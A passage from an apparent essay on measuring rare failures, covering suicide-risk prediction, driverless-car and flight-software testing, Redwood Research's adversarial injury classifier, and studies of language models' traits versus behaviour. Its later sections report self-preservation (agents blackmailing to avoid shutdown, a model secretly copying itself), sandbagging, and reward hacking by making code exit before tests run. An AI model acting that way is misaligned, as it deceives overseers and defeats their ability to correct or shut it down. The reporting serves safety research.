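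Changing the cutoff does not solve the problem. In *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* (2023), Barak-Corren and colleagues tried several cutoffs on the records of 7,560 patients with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom later showed suicidal behaviour. A strict cutoff flagged 387 patients and caught 12 of the 52. A very lenient one caught 47 but flagged 3,961 patients, more than half the total. The positive predictive value was about 3% with the strict cutoff and about 1% with the lenient one.

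More data would help only up to a point. Fanshawe and Fazel mention a machine-learning study that examined 2,978 risk factors in a dataset with 222 suicide events. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per factor, or nearly 30,000 events in this case, so the study ran a serious risk of finding coincidental patterns. Larger databases reduce that risk but don't raise the base rate. They mostly contain routine demographic and clinical information, and seldom record the short-term changes in symptoms and behaviour that may precede a crisis.

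### Predicting for the next few days

A clinician deciding whether someone can go home tonight needs a forecast for hours or days, but most studies cover months or years. Teismann and colleagues use published suicide rates and the accuracy that Large and colleagues found to estimate the number of false alarms for every correct one among patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital. The estimate is about 77 over a year, 220 over the first month, 660 over the first week and 4,600 over a single day.

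These figures are modelled and assume that a test works equally well over a day and over a year. An assessment of someone's present state might predict better over a day than a score based mainly on their history, but there are reasons to doubt that it would predict nearly well enough. According to Teismann and colleagues, suicidal thoughts vary greatly in intensity, the step from a decision to an act can be rapid, and half or more of the people with such thoughts do not disclose them. In the studies they cite, between 11% and 17% of people who had attempted suicide reported neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand. There may have been little to find in an earlier interview with those people.

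Courts have sometimes heard much more confident forecasts. Nielssen and colleagues describe a British case in which experts' estimates of a patient's chance of suicide within days of leaving hospital ranged from 5% to 70%. Even the lowest estimate is more than 80 times the average first-week risk that Teismann and colleagues use. The patient's risk may well have been above average, but no known method could have supported such estimates. The experts also gave them after the death, when it is easy to overestimate how foreseeable it was.

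### What a high relative risk is good for

The argument for keeping risk scores is that they identify groups whose risk is many times higher than that of other patients. This relative risk can be large even when the positive predictive value is tiny. The table compares the two measures and adds a study that Nielssen and colleagues describe, of American soldiers in the year after they left a psychiatric hospital.

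| Study | Share of suicides that the high-risk group contained | Share of the high-risk group who died by suicide | Risk compared with other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokorny, five years | 45% | 3.7% | 4 times |
| Large and colleagues, about five years | 56% | 5.5% | 6 times |
| US Army, one year | just over half | 1.3% | 22 times |
| Machine learning, pooled cohorts | 45% | 6% | about 15 times |

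The Army model had the highest relative risk and the lowest positive predictive value. Its high-risk group made up only 5% of the sample but accounted for 36 deaths, more than all the other patients combined. Still, almost 99% of that group did not die by suicide during the year.

A group flagged as high-risk can have a high relative risk and still include most of the people tested. *Relationship Between Hopelessness and Ultimate Suicide* reports on 1,958 psychiatric outpatients, 17 of whom later died by suicide. A hopelessness questionnaire identified 16 of the 17, and patients above its cutoff had 11 times the risk of the others. These figures imply that the cutoff flagged about 1,160 patients, or roughly 60% of those tested. The result is more useful for reassuring the other 40% than for deciding whom to help, and even that reassurance is uncertain because only one death occurred among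 them.

A risk score can help direct care even when it can't predict which individuals will die by suicide. Suppose 700 of 100,000 patients will die by suicide, a base rate of 0.7%. At their pooled accuracy, the machine-learning algorithms would flag about 5,280 patients, including 315 of the 700. A follow-up programme that filled 5,280 places at random would reach about 37 of the 700. If the programme prevented a tenth of the deaths among those it reached, using an algorithm to fill the places would save about 31 lives instead of four, although nobody could tell which patients would otherwise have died.

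People whom a model wrongly flags may also need help. *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?* examined Norwegian adolescents whom a model had wrongly classed as having attempted suicide. Depending on the cutoff, they were between three and seven times as likely to report a first attempt in a later survey as adolescents correctly classed as not having done so. Fanshawe and Fazel argue that raising the estimate of a patient's risk from 1% to between 5% and 10% can inform care if a clinician considers it alongside other evidence. Clinicians can also try to change some of the factors that contribute to the score, such as a patient having stopped treatment.

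Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation that supports this use. If specificity is 95%, follow-up contact could be cost-effective when the test's sensitivity is at least 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy when it is at least 36%. The pooled algorithms have a sensitivity of 45%, which is above both thresholds. Spittal and colleagues still object that more than half of the people who go on to die would fall below the cutoff and not receive the intervention. In the example above, offering the same programme to everyone would save 70 lives instead of 31.

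Nielssen and colleagues argue that because most high-risk patients would never have died by suicide, any intervention they receive must be fairly harmless. But if a harmless intervention works, it is hard to justify withholding it from lower-risk patients, who are also far more likely to die by suicide than the general public. In a Danish study, the suicide rate among psychiatric inpatients as a whole was 72 times the community's rate. The argument is convincing for cheap help, such as a phone call or a crisis plan, but weaker for scarce and expensive treatment. A service has to choose who gets that treatment, and a risk score may be a better guide than chance or the order of the waiting list.

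### Care that does not depend on prediction

Official guidance in England has moved away from sorting patients by predicted risk. According to Teismann and colleagues, the 2022 self-harm guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells clinicians not to use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. Instead, a mental health professional should carry out a psychosocial assessment after an episode of self-harm. Its aims include understanding with the patient why it happened and making sure the patient is offered the care they need.

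American guidance is less uniform. Spittal and colleagues note that the US Preventive Services Task Force stops short of recommending that primary care doctors screen their patients for suicide risk, whereas the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends asking every patient over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. The two bodies address different settings. A clinician can ask about suicidal thoughts and still reject risk categories, because the answers can guide a conversation about treatment even if they cannot predict a death.

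In needs-based care, the clinician generally asks the patient to describe how the crisis developed and looks for causes that treatment or practical help might change, such as substance use, a relationship breaking down or an untreated illness. Teismann and colleagues report an initial study in which an interview that let patients tell their own story reduced suicidal thoughts more than a standard risk assessment did. They also describe a service on Australia's Gold Coast that replaced risk categories with an assessment of the patient's needs and the severity of their present state. This change was associated with a 35% fall in repeat presentations for suicide attempts. Other changes at the service might explain part of that fall, but the result is some evidence that giving up risk categories need not make care less safe.

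Clinicians can also offer to write a safety plan with every patient in crisis. The plan includes whom to contact in an emergency. Teismann and colleagues cite studies in which brief safety planning reduced repeat attempts, even when emergency departments provided it. They recommend discussing how to limit access to lethal means as part of the planning, and doing so even if there is no time for a full plan.

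Limiting access to lethal means protects people whom no assessment would have identified. Nielssen and colleagues recommend designing all psychiatric wards to reduce the opportunity for suicide, and limiting the availability of lethal means more widely where possible. A safer ward protects patients whether or not they have disclosed suicidal thoughts. It also protects them without anyone having to predict when a crisis will come, which matters if a person can act soon after deciding to. Teismann and colleagues advise clinicians to agree with the patient on how to limit access at home, because imposing restrictions could damage the trust on which the rest of the care depends.

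Detaining someone in hospital is harder to settle this way, because no service could detain everyone. Nielssen and colleagues argue that predicted risk alone should never justify detention. As an alternative to predicted risk, Large and Christopher Ryan proposed letting clinicians override a patient's wishes only if the patient lacks the capacity to decide, meaning the ability to understand the situation, apply the information to themselves, weigh the options and express a choice. Clinicians would then judge the patient's present state instead of forecasting what the patient will do. This can still be difficult, because hopelessness and severe psychological pain may impair the ability to weigh options, and clinicians disagree about when this impairment amounts to a lack of capacity.

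## Driverless cars and flight software: how much failure-free testing is enough

Engineers can come close to putting a machine through a thousand crises and counting how many end badly, which a psychiatrist cannot do with a patient. The obvious response to a rare failure is therefore to keep testing until a long record without failures makes one implausible. Engineers can calculate how long that record must be with simple arithmetic.

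### The rule of three

As in the first section, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability of failure in each. Given a clean record, we can ask how large p could be before such a record would be surprising. By the usual convention, a surprise is something with less than a 5% chance of happening, so the limit is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

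p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three says that after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand clean tests put the limit at 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. The 10,000 clean runs in the first section's example put the limit at 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times that model's true failure rate. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests.

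A system can meet the target and still fail such a test. One that fails once in a million uses would get through 3 million tests without a failure only 5% of the time, and one ten times better would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the tester then needs 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million. Unrepresentative test prompts also remain a problem, since a million failure-free tests of a chatbot in English put no upper limit on how often it fails in Welsh.

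### What driverless miles can settle

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the time of the report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

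A real fleet will eventually have some deaths, and its operator then has to estimate the death rate by counting them. The relative error of a count shrinks as the square root of the number of events grows, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take 400 years. More common outcomes need far fewer miles, as Kalra and Paddock's formulas show.

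| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no failures | Miles needed to estimate the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Waymo's robotaxis have since driven nearly the distance in the first row. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that they have covered 271 million miles without a driver. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction at 82%. If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, Waymo had about 185 injury crashes and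 human drivers would have had about 1,025. A count of 185 is enough to estimate Waymo's rate to within about 14%, so chance cannot explain the gap.

The choice of comparison is a bigger source of doubt than chance. Waymo's benchmark is about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, roughly five times the national rate of reported injuries in the table. City streets and corrections for unreported crashes may explain the difference, but the size of the claimed reduction depends on both. Waymo's cars also drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, so there is often nobody inside to injure (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Empty cars cannot be the whole explanation, because Loupia reports an even wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists. An independent study covering about 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate for Waymo,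 with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

So the miles driven are enough to judge crash and injury rates on average, but not necessarily in each place. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. The number of crashes can also rise while the rate falls. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

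Deaths are still too rare to show whether driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national human rate, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles. If a driverless fleet had no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the human rate. A single death would raise the limit to about 1.75. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have one death or none over that distance about 21% of the time. Waymo's claim in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) makes a lower death rate likely, if serious crashes and fatal ones mostly have the same causes.

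The total distance is even less informative about a fault that affects many cars at once, such as a bad software update, because a million miles driven by cars running the same software are closer to one trial than to a million.

### Flight software

Aviation sets a much stricter target than the human death rate on the roads. The most commonly quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is reasonable because it still leaves a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

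By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy. In the 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the first failure among 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to appear on average.

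Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much a clean record should reassure someone who starts with no opinion about the system. Under their assumptions, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours of testing without a failure has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours without one, and about a one in a thousand chance of getting through the next million. Any greater confidence has to rest on evidence besides the test.

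Testers can find and fix faults instead of waiting for a clean record. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, though, so each later one takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. In one set of data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from another program, which failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

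A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a failure-free test record from before the fix does not fully apply to the repaired program. The same is true of a language model after further training, which can change its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

Redundancy works well against worn-out parts, and engineers have tried to use it against software errors. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some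 inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

Testing may not reveal joint failures in a very reliable system. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent. The system would fail hundreds of times more often than they had calculated.

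### What engineers add to testing

Since testing falls short, engineers also rely on evidence about how they built the system. Littlewood and Strigini go through the main kinds and find that each helps less than one might hope:

- **The track record of the method.** If a company's last ten systems all met their targets, and we knew nothing else, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. This is useful, but it is nowhere near the confidence that aviation requires.
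- **Mathematical proof.** Engineers can prove that a program matches its specification. The proof may contain errors, and the specification may not match the real world.
- **Safety margins.** A bridge that holds twice its normal load will probably hold the normal load. Software has no reliable equivalent, because it fails on particular combinations of events, which need not be extreme.
- **Simple and gradual design.** Small changes to a trusted design leave less room for mistakes, and a simple safety system separate from the main one is easier to check.

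Combining these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that they would still fall short, often by several orders of magnitude. The aviation software standard of the time prescribed good practice instead of requiring a numerical failure rate, on the grounds that no method could estimate one with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounted to demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that could not establish it.

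Another option is to design the surrounding system so that safety depends less on the software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free tests can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection must get it from separate safety mechanisms.

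Littlewood and Strigini returned to the argument two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Some engineers had used the argument to defend the aviation standard, saying that regulators should not ask for what nobody can show. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that choosing between sets of good practices still requires judging which makes accidents less likely. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

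Computers had also become fast enough to run very large numbers of simulated tests. That shifts the doubt from the number of tests to their quality, including whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct. Similarly, a developer can run 3 million prompts through a language model, but if the automatic judge misses a certain kind of harmful answer, running more prompts will not reveal it.

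### Low stakes and high stakes

How much of this matters depends on how much harm a failure would do. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, who works on the problem of making AI systems do what people want, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only average behaviour over a long period matters, where "long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

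In that situation, developers do not have to foresee every difficult input. When a new kind of input appears, the system may perform badly for a while, but they can retrain it on what happened. The mistakes do little harm overall because each one is small and developers correct the problem soon.

Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions that pass before retraining can take account of a mistake, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, within a fixed multiple of

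ρk√T

As T rises from 10,000 to 1 million, this expression grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls by a factor of ten. Researchers can prove bounds of this kind for simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but has no proof.

The expression also shows that the argument fails when one decision can destroy most of what people care about, because ρ is then so large that the bound is uninformative. The first section's example of a model that can delete a hospital's records is one such case. Developers can sometimes lower ρ, for instance by requiring a person to approve every deletion.

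Permanent harm does not always make a setting high-stakes. A road death is irreversible, but Kalra and Paddock could still compare rates, because society already accepts some deaths in return for travel and no single crash threatens society as a whole. A fault that made every robotaxi in a city accelerate at once would be different, because retraining would come too late to prevent the harm.

Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano warns that things could deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that people do not understand. The definition also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control from people. He calls the rest of the problem "handling catastrophes" and says he does not quite know how to formulate it.

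### Redwood Research's attempt at near-zero failure

Christiano also proposed an early experiment on that harder part. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a harmless task to stand in for a dangerous one in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). The system was given three sentences of a story and had to write a next sentence in which no character was injured.

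One language model generated sentences. A second, smaller model, the classifier, estimated how likely each sentence was to describe an injury and blocked it if the estimate was above about 0.2%. Any description of an injury that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophe. The threshold was so low that the classifier also blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but human raters found the remaining output about as good as unfiltered text.

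The team then used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail and training it on them. There were three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier failed to recognise, which gave about 1,500 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a larger language model, paraphrased such examples to produce about 12,500 more.
3. Contractors produced about 4,900 more with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

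To measure the effect on ordinary text, the researchers had people label 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier and the final one, after all three rounds, each missed two of the injuries. That is 0.08% of the injuries and one in 50,000 of all passages.

The test was too small to have much chance of detecting an improvement. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a rate this low to within 20% would take 96 misses, which would require about 4.8 million labelled passages. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure such reliable classifiers.

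They did find a difference when people attacked the classifier deliberately. With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The failures contractors found in the final classifier also tended to be less blatant. The classifier had become harder for those contractors to fool, but there is no way to convert these times into a failure rate in ordinary use.

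A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) gave a more critical assessment. The project had aimed for a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury, but it "fell well short of that target". Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples. One researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and found a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. The team also regretted that its first announcement had been too positive.

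Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. If so, the classifier had become more cautious about text that looked like an attack but no better at recognising injuries elsewhere. The contractors had also written mostly borderline cases, because their instructions rewarded them for getting the lowest possible score. Redwood thought it should have trained on the worst failures and updated the classifier much more often, so that the contractors had to keep finding new tactics.

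The experiment leaves open whether adversarial training can work. The classifier was small even for 2022, and Redwood thought that poor choices in training could explain the result. Its other main regret was the choice of task. A classifier could let an injury through because it had misunderstood the story, and a more capable model would make fewer mistakes of that kind. The catastrophes that worried the team most, such as an AI system hacking the data centre it runs on, require a lot of skill. Redwood therefore wanted future experiments to use failures that only a capable model could produce, and that the model could avoid simply by not attempting them.

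## Language models' average trait scores and what the models do

Predicting whether a capable model will attempt something harmful requires knowing its tendencies. The obvious way to measure those is to average many observations, as Epstein did with people. This works only if models have traits that appear in more than one kind of situation.

### How researchers score a model's traits

The easiest way to measure a model's traits is with a questionnaire. Researchers give the model statements written for people, such as "I am quick to express an opinion", and ask it to rate how much it agrees with each. They can also describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, or what it would advise a user to do. A third method is to give the model a task and record its behaviour.

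Because a model samples its answers, researchers usually ask each question several times and average the results. Some instead calculate the average directly from the probability the model gives to each possible answer, which is equivalent to asking the question an unlimited number of times.

Repeating a question is much easier with a model than with a person. A student asked the same question twenty times would get bored or remember earlier answers, whereas each new conversation with a model normally starts afresh. But twenty answers to one prompt all come from a single situation. The Carleton study showed that such a record is a poor guide to a student's behaviour in other situations, and the same could be true of models.

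### Questionnaires and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questionnaires covered self-regulation and the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times under each combination of three sets of instructions and three settings for randomness. The models also did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

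- For risk-taking, the researchers asked how many of 32 cards the model would turn over when some cards win points and others lose them.
- For social bias, they asked it to match names from different social groups with good or bad words.
- For honesty, they compared its stated confidence in factual answers with its accuracy, and with its confidence when it reviewed the same answers.
- For sycophancy, they checked whether its answer to a moral dilemma changed when a user stated the opposite opinion.

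In *The Personality Illusion*, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, about what chance would give. Qwen3-235B matched the human direction 82% of the time and was the only model to do clearly better than chance. Telling the models to adopt an agreeable personality sharply raised their self-ratings for agreeableness but hardly changed their sycophancy. The paper's plain-language summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, concludes that models' words are "not a reliable guide to their behavior".

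The models are now old, and none of them reasoned at length before answering. The analysis also differs from Epstein's because it relates differences among each model's own repeated questionnaire answers to differences in that model's behaviour. Much of that variation is probably random, and there is no reason to expect random variation in questionnaire answers to predict behaviour in a card game. Epstein's claim was about differences between individuals, so testing it requires comparing the averages of many models.

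Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues made that comparison for 25 models in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026). The researchers, from Google and two universities, turned 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice on a choice between two actions. In one, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user has not checked their savings or work schedule. For each scenario, ten people picked the action they thought was better. All ten preferred waiting in this one, but Grok 4 advised booking at once.

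Each model answered each scenario 20 times. To compare advice with self-ratings, the researchers used only scenarios on which people were fairly divided, since a model might reasonably go against its usual tendency when one answer is plainly right. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The models' ranking by self-rating also often differed from their ranking by advice.

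Both sides of this comparison were averages over many items, so random error in single answers is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The two averages seem to measure different things, and adding more items would not fix that. The mismatch may also be partly due to how alike the models' self-ratings were. When all the models describe themselves as cautious, the small differences between them may mean very little.

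### Steady answers to the same scenario

Models' behaviour could still show traits despite the failure of questionnaires. The 20 repeated answers show that models are very steady within a scenario. Even where people split evenly, a model favoured the same action in more than 91% of its answers on average. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models, agreement never fell below 83%.

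Comparing one model with ten people exaggerates the contrast, because one person might also give the same answer 20 times. The researchers had also told the models to commit to a single action. Still, the models' consistency affects what an average score means. Suppose a model recommends the impulsive action in half of its answers overall, but gives the same answer to any one scenario 91% of the time. The scenario then accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in its answers, and random sampling accounts for the rest.

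Even when a model's overall score is 50%, its next answer to a scenario it has already faced is fairly predictable. Its earlier answers to that scenario are the best guide, and the overall score adds little to them. For a scenario the model hasn't faced, the score gives only even odds.

This steadiness may not hold when the context changes. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave models moral dilemmas with short, irrelevant stories added, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell earlier in the day. In dilemmas with no clear right answer, the stories shifted the probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

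Even when one action was clearly right, adding unpleasant stories to the prompt lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B chose it by about 30 percentage points. Neutral stories caused most of that drop too, and unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points more. Three of the four models in these text experiments were small (the fourth was GPT-4.1), so the effect may be weaker in the best current systems. Still, real prompts often contain irrelevant paragraphs, and repeating one prompt 20 times cannot show how adding such a paragraph would change the answer.

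### When an average matches no actual behaviour

A model's average score can be stable without describing anything the model does. Suppose researchers test how a model chooses between honesty, kindness and obedience to its instructions when these conflict, both in medical questions and in family disputes. The table shows how often it puts one value ahead of another.

| | Medical questions | Family disputes | Average |
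|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over kindness | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Kindness over obedience | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Honesty over obedience | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Resulting order | honesty, obedience, kindness | kindness, honesty, obedience | honesty, kindness, obedience |

On average, the model ranks honesty first, kindness second and obedience third, but it doesn't follow that order in either situation. A hospital that relied on the average would expect the model to favour kindness over instructions in 70% of conflicts, but with medical questions the model does so in only 40%.

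Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found something similar in real models. They gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each sentence described a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of choices.

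A set of choices fits a ranking only if it is transitive, meaning that a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C also judges A worse than C. When a probability of one half was enough to count as a preference, 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking. When the threshold was 90%, eight did. Swapping the order of the descriptions changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies in 26 of 30 comparisons.

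The researchers then averaged each model's 12 sets. This produced a clear ranking for four of the five models, and the four rankings were almost the same, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's 12 individual sets.

Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact. The warning is fair, but the term may understate what the average captures. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so an exact match is a strict standard. Averaging over both orders of presentation is a normal way to cancel a bias towards the option shown first. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 consistent rankings, so the average reflects a real tendency, although the examples of physical harm were more severe than those of disloyalty.

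A developer could reasonably use the averaged ranking to predict that these models will usually treat an injury as worse than a betrayal, but it would be a poor guide to how any one model would settle a particular conflict. The models also had to choose without reasoning first, and their choices might be more orderly if they were allowed to reason.

### From described scenarios to real tasks

A model that only answers questions cannot delete a hospital's records. That takes an agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Engineers call this software a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers to described scenarios are unlikely to represent what the same model does as an agent. They give four reasons:

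1. A described scenario states the important facts in a few sentences, whereas an agent has to find them among a mass of irrelevant material.
2. A scenario usually offers a few ready-made options. An agent builds its own course of action from small steps, each of which may look harmless.
3. A scenario usually ends with one answer, but an agent sees the results of each step and adjusts.
4. The scaffold changes how the model processes information, by prompting it to plan and by giving it a memory.

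They illustrate the first difference with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model is told about the situation and that it could secretly copy itself, then asked whether it would. An agent in that position would see colleagues' lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, with no sign that it faced a moral decision.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents, even when no one used a trick to get round their training. In another experiment, agents from all the leading developers resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases. These experiments bear directly on the claim, but some of the pair's other evidence is less relevant because it concerns ability rather than how a model is inclined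 to treat people. For instance, one scaffold raised a model's success rate on a mathematical puzzle from about 7% to 74%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their case is preliminary and that the question remains open.

A trait score can be useful even if it doesn't match how a model behaves as an agent. Every model might behave worse as an agent than its answers suggest, while the models with the best answers still behave best as agents. The score would then help a developer choose between models, though it would not show how often the chosen model fails. Testing whether models rank the same way on both requires measuring answers and agent behaviour in the same models.

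Taubenfeld and colleagues offer a version of this reply, citing research suggesting that models' dispositions persist through complex interactions. They conclude that a model must behave well in a single exchange if it is to behave well in longer ones. The argument is strong for their own subject, because people do ask chatbots for advice and the described scenario is close to that task, but it is weaker for an agent that runs a company's computers.

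There is also some evidence of internal causes that could link behaviour across situations. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) searched the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model for features related to the Big Five. One feature was active in 347 of 500 conscientious reactions to everyday situations and in 31 of 500 careless reactions to the same situations. After the researchers reworded all the reactions, the figures were 349 and 20, so its activity did not depend simply on particular words.

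Strengthening or weakening such features shifted the model's choices in the expected directions across a separate set of situations and changed its performance on social tasks. We would expect this if the model had something like traits. Artificially changing a feature shows that it can influence behaviour, but not how much it matters in normal use. Zhang and colleagues studied one small model and did not test it as an agent.

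### Do mild and severe misbehaviour go together?

Small lapses are far more common than disasters, so developers can count them. If the same trait produced both, developers could use a model's rate of small lapses as a warning of a severe act that had not yet appeared in any test.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) looked for such a trait by comparing 24 models on 37 kinds of behaviour, ranging from flattery to long-term sabotage. They used 904 scenarios, including conversations with several turns and simulated tools. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others. The average correlation between behaviours was .54, and a single factor accounted for 60% of the variation.

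Models that behave well in one respect therefore seem to behave well in others, but the reason is unclear. The common factor correlated .72 with the models' general capability, so the two share about half their variance. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that developers may train their models against many failings at once. Their sample is small for this kind of analysis, with fewer models than behaviours. Each behaviour's score is an average over about 24 scenarios, so the correlations between single acts would be lower, as they were for the schoolchildren's cheating tests.

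The exceptions matter most for severe acts. Self-preservation was almost unrelated to the common factor, with a loading (its correlation with the factor) of −.11, so a model's good record on the other 36 behaviours would be almost useless for predicting whether it would act to protect itself. Sandbagging, or deliberately hiding an ability, had a loading of only .23, probably because nearly every model scored close to the maximum. The summer-camp researchers had the same problem with physical aggression after praise, and the acts that developers most want to predict are likely to be just as rare.

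Training experiments give more direct evidence, because researchers can teach a model a mild form of misbehaviour and see whether more serious forms follow. Most of these experiments use reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Reward hacking means earning the score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before tests can find its errors.

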